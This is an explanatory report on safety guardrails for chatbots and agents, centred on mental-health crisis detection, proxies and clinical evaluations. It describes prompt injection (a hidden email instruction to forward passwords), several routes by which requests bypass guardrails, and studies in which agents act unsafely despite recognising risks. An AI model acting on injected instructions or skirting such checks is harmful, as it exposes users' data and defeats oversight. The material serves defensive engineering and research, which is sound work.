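The service only reports these results, and the company's own software has to act on them. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes the full rewrite loop. The rewrite prompt contains the draft, the translated statements and the broken rules. AWS suggests a limit of two to five rounds, after which the software returns either the best draft with a warning or a default message. A warning may be acceptable for an uncertain answer about a lamp, but a suicidal user should get the default message. The guide doesn't report how often rewriting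 succeeds.

The guide also describes a way for the check to fail open without anyone noticing. Some AWS interfaces require developers to tag the text that the service should check. If they forget, the request succeeds with no error message, and the reply reaches the customer unchecked. To catch this, AWS advises developers to confirm that a usage counter in the response is above zero.

AWS made the service generally available in August 2025. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that replies follow a company's rules. According to the documentation, however, the solver's result is reliable only if the translation is right, and a "valid" result covers only the parts of a reply that the rules have variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the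 example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may mark the claim as valid.

Much therefore depends on how well the company describes its variables. If a variable for length of employment is described only as how long someone has worked, the service may fail to convert "2 years" into 24 months. In June 2026, AWS added tools to help customers improve their rules, including one that uses test questions they have written. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (AWS, 2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well a policy is defined.

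### Revising instead of refusing

Some of the best measurements of a rewrite loop come from studies of AI agents. In these studies, the guardrail checks each action the agent plans before the agent takes it, because some actions, such as deleting files, can't be undone.

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent processes. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords. Refusing the whole task would stop the attack, but the user would not get the summary.

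*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tri-Guard, a guardrail model trained to choose between three decisions. "Proceed" lets the action go ahead, and "refuse" ends a task that is harmful in itself. "Update" returns written feedback to the agent, which makes a new plan without the harmful part. Tri-Guard then checks the new plan.

The team trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on examples of agents' work with feedback written by GPT-5.4. The table gives averages for four agent models under two kinds of prompt injection. The middle row is for the original Qwen model in the same loop.

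| Guardrail | Successful attacks | User tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 5% | 26% | 57% |
| Tri-Guard | 10% | 69% | 20% |

The untrained guardrail stopped nearly all attacks, but mostly by making the agent refuse. Tri-Guard, which was trained, let about twice as many attacks through, but the agents completed more than twice as many tasks. The guardrail therefore needed both the option to request a revision and training on when to use it.

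A similar choice arises when a support chatbot's mostly good reply contains one dangerous sentence. Replacing the whole reply with a fixed message would remove the danger, but also everything that responded to the user. Revising the reply could keep the useful part but leaves more room for error.

### How many attempts are worthwhile

Sun and colleagues allowed at most three attempts at each step of a task. Of the 1,885 cases in which Tri-Guard requested an update, 93.4% were settled after one revision, 4.1% after a second, and 2.5% reached the limit. A case was settled if the new plan passed or if Tri-Guard refused it. The second revision settled only about 62% of the remaining cases, which suggests that they were harder.

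*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a much simpler verifier. The study first compared how often models recognize risks with how often they act safely, using 328 simulated situations. The models recognized more than 98% of the risks when given a short, abstract description, and 60% to 88% when given the full record of an agent's actions. When acting as the agent themselves, they behaved safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

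These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every situation was risky, so a model that always answered "yes, this is risky" would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The team also built the situations from runs in which agents had already acted dangerously, which makes a low score on the third test more likely. Still, the results fit what Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues observed in chatbots, which could label a message as a crisis and then answer it as an ordinary question.

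If a model is better at recognizing a risk than at avoiding one, a second copy of it can serve as a verifier. In Tang and colleagues' system, this copy critiques each action the agent proposes, and the agent tries again. Before the critique, the system turns the details into an abstract description, because the models did best with those. In one example involving financial data, the verifier on its own flagged the range of dates, but with the abstract description it identified the main problem, which was that the agent was about to share sensitive information without the user's consent.

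Across eight models, the average share of safe outcomes was 14% with no safety measures, 45% with safety instructions in the prompt, and 69% with the verifier and the abstract descriptions. For most models, the agents were about as helpful with the verifier as with the safety instructions alone. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may have a higher share of safe outcomes without any safety measures.

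The team varied the number of critiques only for GPT-4o-mini. The first critique produced most of the safety improvement, and later ones added little. For a chatbot, these results favor one or two rewrites, followed by a fixed message that clinicians have written and tested in advance.

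## Connecting one guardrail to proprietary and open-weight models

All the stages described so far take in text and return text, so a clinic that built its guardrail around GPT-5-chat should be able to switch to an open-weight model and keep the rest of the system. The switch is easy only if the guardrail doesn't rely on anything the new model lacks. Even then, the new model may not follow the same instructions as well.

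### What the guardrail can use

An API gives developers much less access to a model than its weights do.

| | Proprietary model over an API | Open-weight model on the developer's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in, text out | Yes | Yes |
| Separate system prompt | Usually | Usually |
| Probabilities of words in the reply | Sometimes, for a few likely words | Yes |
| Internal activations | No | Yes |
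| Control over the version | Until the provider retires it | As long as the developer keeps the files |

With open weights, a developer could train a small classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The classifier could perhaps detect signs of a crisis in the response model's activations before the model writes an ordinary answer. But GPT-5-chat's API doesn't provide activations, and a classifier trained on one open-weight model won't work on another because each network arranges its activations differently. A guardrail that has to work with any model can therefore only send messages and receive text. This rules out some useful techniques, such as forcing the model to begin its reply with a refusal, which Huang and colleagues suggest but some APIs don't allow.

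The restriction applies only to the response model. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) presents a guard model whose sensitivity depends on the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first word of its verdict. That probability comes from the guard model, which is open-weight, so the response model can still be proprietary.

Areias and colleagues used only the text output of their two response models. Qwen3.5-27B has open weights, but they accessed it through an API with default settings, as they did GPT-5-chat. They stored no memory on the model's side and sent the conversation so far with every call. This makes switching models easier, because a new model receives the whole history with the next message.

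### The proxy pattern

A chatbot program sends its requests to a web address where the model runs. A proxy is a server that receives these requests instead, passes them on to the model and returns the replies. Many model servers accept the format of OpenAI's chat API, in which a request names a model and lists the messages so far. If the proxy uses the same format, the chatbot program needs only a new address and usually a new access key.

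Suppose the user with the failing marriage writes, "I want to end it." The program sends the clinic's system prompt, the earlier messages and the new message to the proxy. The proxy runs the detector and the verifier, adds the directive to the system prompt, and forwards the edited prompt and the messages to the response model. It then checks the reply and returns it to the program in the usual format, and the program never handles the directive.

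*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a working proxy called Guard. PLLuM is a family of open Polish language models that six research institutions built with government funding. Guard copies OpenAI's format, so existing programs can connect to it without code changes. It combines lists of banned expressions, three classifiers trained on Polish text and a detector for personal data. For models without a separate place for a system prompt, Guard embeds the instructions itself. When a complete reply breaks a rule, Guard can send the model a "repair prompt", check the new version and then deliver it, or it can return preset text instead.

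An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 prompts to test the whole system, which should disallow 1,000 of them. Guard was right on 94% of both the neutral and the adversarial prompts. Because the test covered Guard together with PLLuM's own models, it is weak evidence about how well Guard works with other models. This is particularly true of the repair prompt, which works only if the response model can revise its own text.

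OpenGuardrails can run as a detection service or as a gateway. With the detection service, the chatbot program submits text for checking before and after each call to the model. The gateway is a proxy that can forward requests to several models. The OpenGuardrails README shows how to adapt an existing program by changing two lines, which set the address and the key. Each request can also carry its own policy, stating which categories count as unsafe and how sensitive the detector should be, so a bank and a creative-writing site could share one server.

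According to NVIDIA, its NeMo Guardrails toolkit can also run as a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. In NVIDIA's *Chat with Guardrailed Model*, one field of the request specifies the response model and a separate object specifies the guardrail settings, so a developer can change the model without changing the settings. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, uses this arrangement to protect a banking agent without modifying the agent's code.

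The imitation isn't always complete. The software company Red Hat includes the toolkit in its OpenShift AI platform, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* warns that the chat interface "is not a transparent proxy". The interface may change, drop or overwrite parts of the request and the reply. For example, a developer's limit on reply length might have no effect.

For programs that use tools or need the request left unchanged, Red Hat suggests calling the model directly and sending the text to a separate interface that only runs checks. Developers must then make sure their program calls that interface. It checks each message independently, which works for finding phone numbers but not for detectors such as MindGuard that need the earlier conversation. Some ready-made checks would be too strict for a support chatbot. In Red Hat's example, the personal-data check blocks the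 message "My name is John Smith".

### What still differs between models

A shared format ensures that a new model can receive the guardrail's instructions, but the model may still treat them differently. The table lists five differences, with a sign of each and a test for it.

| Difference | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to injected instructions | Crisis replies leave out required elements or repeat them every turn | Run the same flagged conversations on each model and count the faults |
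| The provider's own filters | Blank replies, errors or stock refusals when users mention suicide | Send these conversations with the guardrail off and see which get no real answer |
| Hidden reasoning | Replies are cut off, or the user sees the model's working notes | Inspect the raw output under the length limit that real users will have |
| Tool calls | The model takes an action, but the checker finds no text | Prompt a forbidden action through a dummy tool |
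| Silent version changes | Replies change although the developer changed nothing | Repeat a fixed set of conversations on a schedule |

How reliably a model follows instructions matters most for protocol injection, and Okike and colleagues' test of Tapaway showed that this varies between models even under the same controller. The failure rate β in Huang and colleagues' formula is therefore specific to the response model, and developers have to measure it again every time they switch models. Areias and colleagues found that their directive improved replies from both models they tried, but they say other model families still need testing.

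A provider's filter can stop a conversation before the protocol has any effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter blocked some of the CRADLE Bench posts. The guardrail should treat a blank reply as a failed draft and send its fixed message. Safety training can also conflict with a protocol less obviously. A model trained to offer a hotline at the first mention of death may do so even when the directive tells it to ask a question first. Areias and colleagues caution that the models they accessed through APIs may have different safeguards from the consumer chatbots built on them, so their layer might add more or less to those products than to the models they tested.

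Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often hide or summarize these steps, so a portable guardrail can't rely on reading them. The steps can still affect the reply. On many APIs they count toward the length limit, so a model that reasons at length about a suicidal message may reach the limit before it answers. An open-weight model on a badly configured server may include its reasoning in the reply. If that reasoning mentions a drug and a dose, even to conclude that the answer should leave them out, the medication check by Lyu and colleagues would reject the reply.

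A model with tools can do harm without writing anything to the user. Suppose the shop's chatbot requests a cash refund for the six-week-old lamp through the payment system. LangWatch, which sells tools for monitoring language models, says in its documentation that its reply check skips such requests because they contain no ordinary text, and advises developers to check the request's details separately. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a component that runs checks before and after every model call, including the intermediate calls that request tools. If the output check fails, the component replaces the request with a policy message, so the tool never runs. The shop still needs a check that can interpret a refund request, because a filter for offensive language would let it through.

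Providers can update the model behind a general name without the developer noticing. Areias and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-5-chat, which keeps results comparable until the provider withdraws that version. Open weights stay the same as long as the developer keeps the files, but updating the software that runs them can still change the output.

A scheduled test needs many conversations to catch such a change. Suppose the share of acceptable replies falls from 90% to 80%. If each run contains N conversations, the standard error of the difference between two runs is:

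√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ N)

With 100 conversations, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and an ordinary significance test would detect the fall only about half the time. Using 400 conversations halves the standard error to 2.5 points, and the test would almost always detect the fall. Most developers would probably have an LLM judge the replies in routine runs and have clinicians review a sample.

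### What "portable" leaves out

Areias and colleagues use "portable" to mean only "independence from the response-generating LLM". Their safety layer still uses its own models. The detector is a proprietary model that they ran on their own server. The verifier was GPT-5-chat, which they accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, even when Qwen3.5-27B generated the replies.

The team changed only the response model, so the experiment doesn't show how the layer would perform with a different verifier. A clinic that replaced GPT-5-chat as the verifier would have to measure sensitivity and specificity again, because another model can reach different verdicts under the same written policy. Changing only the response model could also affect detection, because the detector reads the whole conversation, and a chatbot that asks direct questions will probably draw out clearer disclosures than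 one that changes the subject.

A clinic may choose an open-weight model for privacy, so that patients' words never leave its own computers. With the published design, every flagged message, including disclosures of suicidal thoughts, would still go to an outside company, along with the conversation before it. Areias and colleagues avoided this problem in their study because all the patients were simulated.

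The PLLuM team (Kocoń and colleagues) faced a similar constraint. Data-protection rules prevented it from using outside APIs to evaluate its models, so it used Llama 3.1-70B, an open-weight model, as its main judge. A clinic could likewise run its own verifier, perhaps the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, but it would need its own evidence that the verifier can apply a clinical policy.

Operators can also mask personal details. Guard replaces names, addresses and phone numbers with labels such as "[PERSON]". This reduces what an outside verifier would learn, but a story about a husband, a brother and a neighbor becomes hard to follow if all three have the same label. Masking also doesn't hide the substance of a disclosure. Logs need the same care as messages, and Red Hat advises operators to stop its tracing tool from recording the content of conversations in live systems.

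The clinic also remains dependent on its suppliers. Once OpenAI or Microsoft withdraws the version of GPT-5-chat that served as the verifier, nobody can rerun the exact system that was tested. Guardrail software can also be withdrawn. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* labels the company's earlier guardrail service as legacy, says that a future version will deprecate it and directs users to NeMo Guardrails. TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, offers three of its guardrails only when it hosts the gateway. A customer that moves the gateway onto its own hardware for privacy has to replace those three.

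Some checks carry less of this risk. Red Hat's documentation shows whether each built-in check needs a language model, an outside server or neither. A search for crisis numbers needs neither and can run offline, unlike a check that judges whether a remark about death is only a figure of speech.

### When part of the guardrail fails

Each added model adds a possible point of failure. Suppose the detector, the verifier and the response model each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently. A flagged message needs all three, and all three work 0.995³, or 98.5%, of the time. Failures therefore affect 1.5% of flagged messages, up from 0.5% with the response model alone.

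Failures are often connected. When GPT-5-chat both writes and verifies, one Azure outage stops the chatbot entirely. If the clinic runs Qwen on its own hardware and uses GPT-5-chat only as the verifier, the chatbot can still reply during the same outage, but without part of its guardrail. Heavy traffic can have a similar effect. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) argues that teams usually give the guardrail only a fraction of the main model's computing capacity, so it overloads first and its checks begin to time out. Failures can also have mundane causes. In one of Red Hat's examples, the credential that lets the guardrail call its models expires after two weeks, and the server runs as a single copy by default.

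The operator has to decide whether the guardrail then fails open, letting text through unchecked, or fails closed, blocking it. An example configuration for Hadrian, another gateway, waits five seconds for a check and then blocks or allows the message, depending on one setting. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a third-party guardrail that fails closed by default and can be set to fail open. LangWatch's check on replies also fails closed by default, and the program receives an error code instead of the reply.

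For a shop, an error message is a reasonable result. A suicidal user who gets "503" in answer to a disclosure is arguably worse off than one who gets an unchecked reply. A support chatbot needs a planned fallback for each part:

- If the verifier is down, the layer can treat every flag as confirmed. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages at the Aegis rates, the directive would then apply to about 1,079 messages instead of 246. Most of those would be false alarms, but the directive tells the model to ask when a signal is unclear, so many users would see only an unnecessary question.
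- If the detector is down, the layer can send every message to the verifier. That would be about nine times its usual load in the same example, so the operator has to reserve capacity or add a short safety instruction to every conversation until the detector recovers.
- If the response model is down, the layer can send a fixed message with a crisis number. A plain server with no language model should hold that message.

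Areias and colleagues did not test such fallbacks. An operator can test them by switching off one component at a time and sending the chatbot a simulated disclosure.

### Paths around the guardrail

A proxy protects only the requests that pass through it. The most obvious way to bypass it is with an old key. A test script that still has the provider's address and key can call the model directly and get unguarded replies. After moving to a proxy, the operator should cancel the old keys and give the new one only to the proxy.

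Other gaps come from settings. In LiteLLM's example, each request has to name the guardrail unless the operator has turned it on by default. If a second team connects its own app to the same gateway and leaves out the name, its requests could skip the guardrail without causing an error. Some gateways screen chat messages but not uploaded files, so a user could attach a suicide note that the detector never receives.

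Changing the response model can bypass some guardrail checks. Respan's *Guardrails (gateway)* describes a program that reaches OpenAI models through Respan's gateway. If a developer replaces the model's name with a bare Claude or Gemini name, the underlying library contacts Anthropic or Google directly, skipping the gateway and any checks in it. Checks inside the program would still run and the chatbot would keep working, so the developer could easily miss the problem.

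An operator can look for such gaps with a harmless test phrase that the guardrail always blocks. If the operator sends it through every app, with every model name, and as both a message and a file, any route that doesn't block it is unprotected. To find routes they don't know about, the operator can compare the provider's bill with the guardrail's log. If the provider charged for 100,400 replies and the log contains 100,000, then 400 replies reached someone unchecked. The verifier needs a separate key for this comparison, since its own calls would otherwise appear on the same bill.

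## Testing whether the guardrail improves replies

A guardrail can catch nearly every crisis and still leave users with poor replies, so detection scores alone can't justify using it. A better test is to have blinded raters compare replies to the same person in the same situation, with and without the guardrail. Areias and colleagues ran such a test between April and June 2026 and published a first version of the results in July.

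### One conversation with two endings

GPT-5-chat rewrote 583 of the Reddit posts in CRADLE Bench as backstories involving self-harm, harm to others or neither. The team then turned about equal numbers of each kind into 200 patient profiles. Each patient had an age, a job, a level of depression and anxiety, and a way of talking, such as minimizing problems or trying to please. Another model, Qwen3-235B, played the patients and ended each conversation when it judged the scenario complete. The median conversation had 13 turns.

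Every patient talked to both GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B. All conversations began with the layer switched on, but it added nothing to the prompt until the pass-gate confirmed a flag. At that point the team split the conversation into two versions, one where the response model received the directive and the layer stayed on, and one where the model continued without the layer. The patient had said the same things to the same model up to the split, so any consistent difference afterwards comes from the layer.

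This produced 800 transcripts. In 136 cases the layer never activated, so the two transcripts were identical and the team kept one of each pair. Two more transcripts failed to generate. That left 662, of which 400 had the layer on and 262 had it off.

Five licensed psychologists from outside the company read the conversations. All five read those of 60 patients, and three read each of the others. They marked every user message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. If they found any risk, they also rated how the chatbot had handled it. They knew that the study was about safety but not that it compared two versions. Each psychologist read both versions of every conversation they were assigned, in random order and with other transcripts in between. A conversation counted as risky if at least one psychologist marked any message as self-harm or harm to others, and 499 of the 662 conversations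 met this criterion.

### How the replies changed

The psychologists sorted the chatbot's handling of each risky conversation into one of four categories. A proper escalation is clear, proportionate to the danger, and focused on the safety issue until the chatbot has addressed it. The table gives the predicted percentage of risky conversations in each category, with 95% credible intervals for two of them.

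| | GPT-5-chat, layer off | GPT-5-chat, layer on | Qwen3.5-27B, layer off | Qwen3.5-27B, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9 (27.9 to 85.9) | 88.5 (68.6 to 96.7) | 28.3 (14.0 to 44.7) | 87.5 (66.0 to 96.0) |
| Under-escalation | 31.5 | 6.2 | 63.9 | 4.3 |
| No escalation | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Over-escalation | 3.9 (0.4 to 14.4) | 5.2 (0.7 to 18.5) | 6.5 (0.7 to 24.8) | 8.1 (1.2 to 28.3) |

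These figures are estimates from a statistical model, not raw counts. The model accounts for some psychologists being stricter than others and for several of them rating the same conversation. The intervals are wide, probably because there were only five psychologists and their ratings differed a good deal. The gains are more certain than the levels because the same people rated both versions. Proper escalation rose by 25.6 percentage points for GPT-5-chat (interval 7.2 to 50.0) and by 59.2 points for Qwen (interval 39.3 to 73.5).

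Even without the layer, responses almost never failed to address a danger at all. When they fell short, they were usually too weak. For example, they gave a general list of resources when the user needed a specific safety step, or returned to ordinary conversation too soon. The layer therefore mainly strengthened responses that already addressed the danger to some extent.

Both models ended up near 88%, and Qwen gained more because it started lower. Areias and colleagues suggest the layer may be especially useful for open-weight models with weaker built-in safety. In the 2025 version of their study, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that an open-weight model failed more often than the commercial ones. But in their later version, the proprietary grok-4-fast did worst on self-harm. Areias and colleagues also tested only one model of each kind, which is too few to establish a pattern.

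The psychologists also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the chatbot kept its connection with the user while responding to the risk. With the layer on, the predicted share of scores of 4 or 5 rose from 55.0% to 70.0% for Qwen and fell from 75.5% to 70.2% for GPT-5-chat. Only Qwen's change was statistically clear. The scale measures how the chatbot handled the risk as well as its warmth. As Areias and colleagues describe it, a 1 covers a chatbot that missed or minimized the risk, and a 5 requires a prompt and clinically appropriate response. Qwen's rapport scores may therefore have risen partly because its escalations improved.

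### Over-escalation by share and by odds

The results for Qwen's over-escalation look contradictory. Its predicted share rose from 6.5% to 8.1%, yet the team reports an odds ratio of 0.42, which normally indicates a decrease. The explanation is that these odds compare over-escalation only with proper escalation:

layer off: 6.5 ÷ 28.3 = 0.23

layer on: 8.1 ÷ 87.5 = 0.09

ratio: 0.09 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 0.4

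In 1,000 risky conversations, Qwen alone would over-escalate in 65 and escalate properly in 283. With the layer, it would over-escalate in 81 and escalate properly in 875, about three times as many, so the ratio of over-escalations to proper escalations fell.

Areias and colleagues argue that the layer probably did not increase over-escalation, citing a probability of 0.012 that it did. That probability refers to the odds of over-escalation, but the over-escalated share matters more to a clinic that worries about frightening its users. The interval for the change in that share runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 10.0, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial increase.

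### How soon the layer reacted

The psychologists' labels can also test detection over whole conversations, which the single-message datasets could not. Of the 400 conversations with the layer on, 264 were risky. The layer activated at some point in 92% of these (89% to 95%) and stayed inactive in 85% of the safe ones (78% to 91%). The table compares the layer's first activation in the risky conversations with the first message any psychologist marked.

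| The layer's first activation | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 | 1.9% |
| On the same turn | 146 | 55.3% |
| One turn later | 37 | 14.0% |
| Two or more turns later | 55 | 20.8% |
| Never | 21 | 8.0% |

Sensitivity was much lower for individual messages. The layer flagged only 57% of those that at least one psychologist had marked as risky, with a specificity of 96%.

Some of this delay arises because the layer was compared with the earliest of at least three psychologists, and psychologists also disagree about when a conversation becomes dangerous. In 25.4% of the conversations where more than one of them found risk, they placed its start more than one turn apart. But if such disagreement explained all of the delay, the layer should have been early more than five times. In about one in five risky conversations, the user sent a worrying message and received at least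 two replies that were not guided by a protocol.

The experiment can't show how much those late reactions matter, because the two versions of a conversation split only when the layer reacts and have the same replies before that. Conversations where the layer never reacts have no second version to compare. The gains in proper escalation therefore mostly measure what happens after the layer detects a danger. A clinic should expect a smaller average gain across all risky conversations, because the layer never reacts in about one in twelve of them.

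### Weak points of the experiment

Testing whole conversations was the right choice. In *TherapyProbe* (2026), three chatbots that had passed direct crisis benchmarks all failed to escalate when simulated users revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. All six models tested in a follow-up failed in the same way.

However, the patients were simulated and instructed to share what was in their backstories. A real person might lie when asked about suicide, or close the app. Another limitation is that GPT-5-chat wrote the backstories, served as the pass-gate and was one of the two response models. It may recognize risk more easily in stories it wrote.

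Having people write the conversations removes that problem. For *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, three licensed clinicians wrote about 100 transcripts of conversations between users and an AI therapist. Such transcripts work well for testing detection, but they can't test the effect of changing a reply because the user's next message is already written.

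Other researchers have measured the simulated patient's condition instead of the reply. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes how the EmoAgent team gave virtual users clinical questionnaires on depression, delusions and psychosis. The virtual users' condition deteriorated in 34.4% of interactions with popular character-based chatbots, and significantly less often with the team's safeguard. Because a language model plays the patient, these scores are weak evidence about how a person would feel.

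Sword Health built the layer and funded the study, with additional funding from the European Union. Nine of the study's ten authors work there, and the tenth has received a fee as a scientific adviser. The outside psychologists and the published transcripts provide real protection against bias. But the code is not public, so other researchers can't simply rerun the layer on new conversations.

A subtler problem is that three of the authors helped design both the layer and the rating scheme. Under the scheme, replies earn credit for a proportionate response, suitable resources, clarification of weak signals and continued attention to the danger, and the layer's directives call for much the same things. The layer thus gave the response model something close to the marking criteria, which the model without the layer didn't have. The test would be fairer if another group of clinicians wrote the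 criteria without seeing the directives.

Krippendorff's alpha for the psychologists' ratings was only 0.43 for escalation and 0.30 for rapport. In a blind comparison, this disagreement mainly adds noise and shouldn't create a difference where none exists. But a reply that one psychologist considers proper may seem too weak or too forceful to another. The comparison also may not have been fully blind, because replies written under a directive could have a recognizable style, and the team did not check whether the raters noticed it.

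The scores for harm to others depend heavily on how the team combined the psychologists' labels. Precision for this category was 0.84 when one psychologist's vote was enough to label a conversation risky, but it fell to 0.55 (0.46 to 0.63) when the team required a majority, so nearly half of these flags lacked majority support. Self-harm precision was 1.00 under both rules. Areias and colleagues defend the one-vote rule by arguing that missing a threat could lead to a death. But a user whom the chatbot wrongly treats as a danger to others may care more about what most psychologists would think.

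Finally, nobody rated the effect of false activations. The layer activated in 264 conversations, of which 243 were risky. The other 21 were safe, but the response model still received a crisis directive. Since self-harm precision was 1.00, nearly all of these 21 must have been false alarms about harm to others. The psychologists rated escalation only if they had found risk, so the over-escalation figures exclude the conversations where an unnecessary crisis response was most likely.

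### Separating the instructions from the detection

The experiment had only two arms, layer on and layer off. Neither arm gave the response model the protocol in its system prompt from the start. The improvement could therefore come from the instructions, their timing, or both. If including the protocol from the start worked just as well, a clinic could do that and do without the detector and the pass-gate.

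Areias and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is insufficient, but they rely on the earlier experiment by Reichenpfader and colleagues, which used a different chatbot and different instructions.

More arms would settle the matter. Each row in this table adds one version of the chatbot to the comparison.

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Response model alone | The starting point |
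| Full protocol always in the system prompt | The gain from better instructions |
| Protocol injected exactly when the scenario reveals a risk | The gain from perfect timing |
| Protocol injected after the detector's flag, without a pass-gate | The loss from the detector's mistakes |
| Full layer | The benefit of checking the flags |

Raters would need to assess safe conversations as well as risky ones. A model that always has a suicide protocol in its prompt may handle a crisis well but respond too cautiously when a user says a deadline is killing them. If so, separate detection would help mainly in safe conversations, which the existing experiment did not rate.

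Such a test has to be fairly large, because two good versions of a chatbot will differ less than a guided and an unguided one. Suppose each scenario runs once with each of two versions. Let d be the difference in their rates of proper escalation, and q the share of pairs in which one version does well and the other does not. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of pairs must be about:

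N = (1.96 × √q + 0.84 × √(q − d²))² ÷ d²

If the permanent protocol produced proper escalation 80% of the time and the full layer 88%, the difference d would be 0.08. If the two versions also got different verdicts in a fifth of the pairs, the test would need about 243 pairs of risky conversations. Areias and colleagues had about that many for their two response models combined.

### Twenty thousand real conversations

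A similar detector and verifier, though not protocol injection, have been tested with real users in Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash. According to the January 2026 version of *Beyond Simulations*, Ash's crisis banner relies on a fast classifier that flags anything that might be relevant and a slower language model that checks the flags. If the model confirms a flag, the app shows the banner and monitors the chatbot's output more closely for up to five turns.

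For a later version of *Beyond Simulations*, the team drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share them. An LLM judge screened each conversation four times. Two psychologists reviewed any conversation that the judge flagged but the classifier system had missed.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
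| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the classifier system | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed suicide or self-harm content | 45 | 35 |
| Of these, no crisis resources from Ash | 3 | 0 |

The classifier system thus missed 80 conversations in which psychologists confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Even if all 456 of its detections were right, it missed about 15% of the relevant conversations that the judge found. In 77 of the 80, however, Ash's conversational model had given crisis resources on its own. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier system flagged nothing, but the conversational model interpreted the symbols as the user had defined them and offered help.

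The three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal intent, and none was a clear case of neglect. One user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" as the session ended, another promised to contact someone they knew, and a third said afterwards that the urge to cut had gone away.

The team puts the failure rate at 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. Those 800 include hundreds in which the classifier system had already shown a banner and others in which the psychologists found no risk. Among the 80 confirmed misses, the rate is 3.75%, or 3 of 80. The judge could also have missed some cases, so psychologists reviewed another 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing its verdicts. They found six with suicide or self-harm content, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

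From this the team calculates that no more than about 0.5% of all conversations are likely to be failures. That figure is low because only 1% of the random sample had any such content. Among conversations that did, six successes out of six are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 46%. The study also had no group without the banner, and it counted whether users received resources, not whether the reply was good, so it doesn't show that the guardrail improved anything. It does show that a capable response model can make up for a weak detector.

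At the same 1% rate, if Areias and colleagues' layer performed as it did in the experiment, about 94% of its activations would be in safe conversations, the kind that nobody rated. The true figure could be much lower, because the experiment's safe patients came from mental-health forums and were probably harder to classify than ordinary users. Even with a specificity of 97%, about three in four activations would be false. A false activation changes the conversation under protocol injection, whereas in Ash's design it only puts a banner on the screen.

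### Bringing in a human clinician

Some developers pass confirmed risks to a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how this worked with Sona, a mental-health chatbot, in two groups of adults recruited online. Everyone filled in a standard depression questionnaire that included a question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Any answer to that question other than "not at all" displayed crisis resources and alerted a team of counselors, who called the user.

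In the first group, 81 of 624 people (13%) triggered an alert. Counselors started trying to reach them after 11.2 minutes on average but got through to only 25, or 31%.

For the second group, the team selected people with at least mild symptoms and added alerts based on their conversations. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, read each conversation after it ended. Over 30 days, 172 of 650 people set off 284 alerts, 50 of which came from conversations. The counselors, who could now also send text messages, reached 73 of the 172 people (42.4%). They worked around the clock on weekdays but not on weekends, when 8 of the 50 conversation alerts came in.

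In an outside test on dialogues labeled by clinical experts, the verifier caught all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 others. The second group excluded any dialogue with an ambiguous signal, so the test left out the cases hardest to judge. The counselors' interviews suggest how much an alert can overstate the danger. Of 71 completed assessments in the second group, 30 found no suicide risk, 40 found a risk that was not immediate, and one found a person with current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan.

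That person had also set off an alert at the start of the study but did not answer calls, emails or texts. A month later, the person answered a text. The counselor contacted the county crisis service, and police made a welfare check. The person denied any intent to die and did not go to a hospital. One case cannot show whether the intervention helped, and the study had no comparison group.

Glasner and colleagues also found that many of the people the counselors never reached kept using the chatbot. In the first group, 48 of 56 had at least one more conversation with Sona after the alert, and in the second, 55 of 99 did. The chatbot's next reply may have been the only response these users received, so a telephone team can't replace a good protocol in the conversation. The seven participants who gave interviews had all heard from a counselor, so their mostly positive comments don't explain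 why others didn't pick up.

### Clinicians or automated judges

Areias and colleagues had psychologists do every rating, which took 2,346 assessments. A clinic that changes its response model every few months can't repeat that work each time. An LLM judge can, but the clinic needs evidence that the judge rates replies the way clinicians do.

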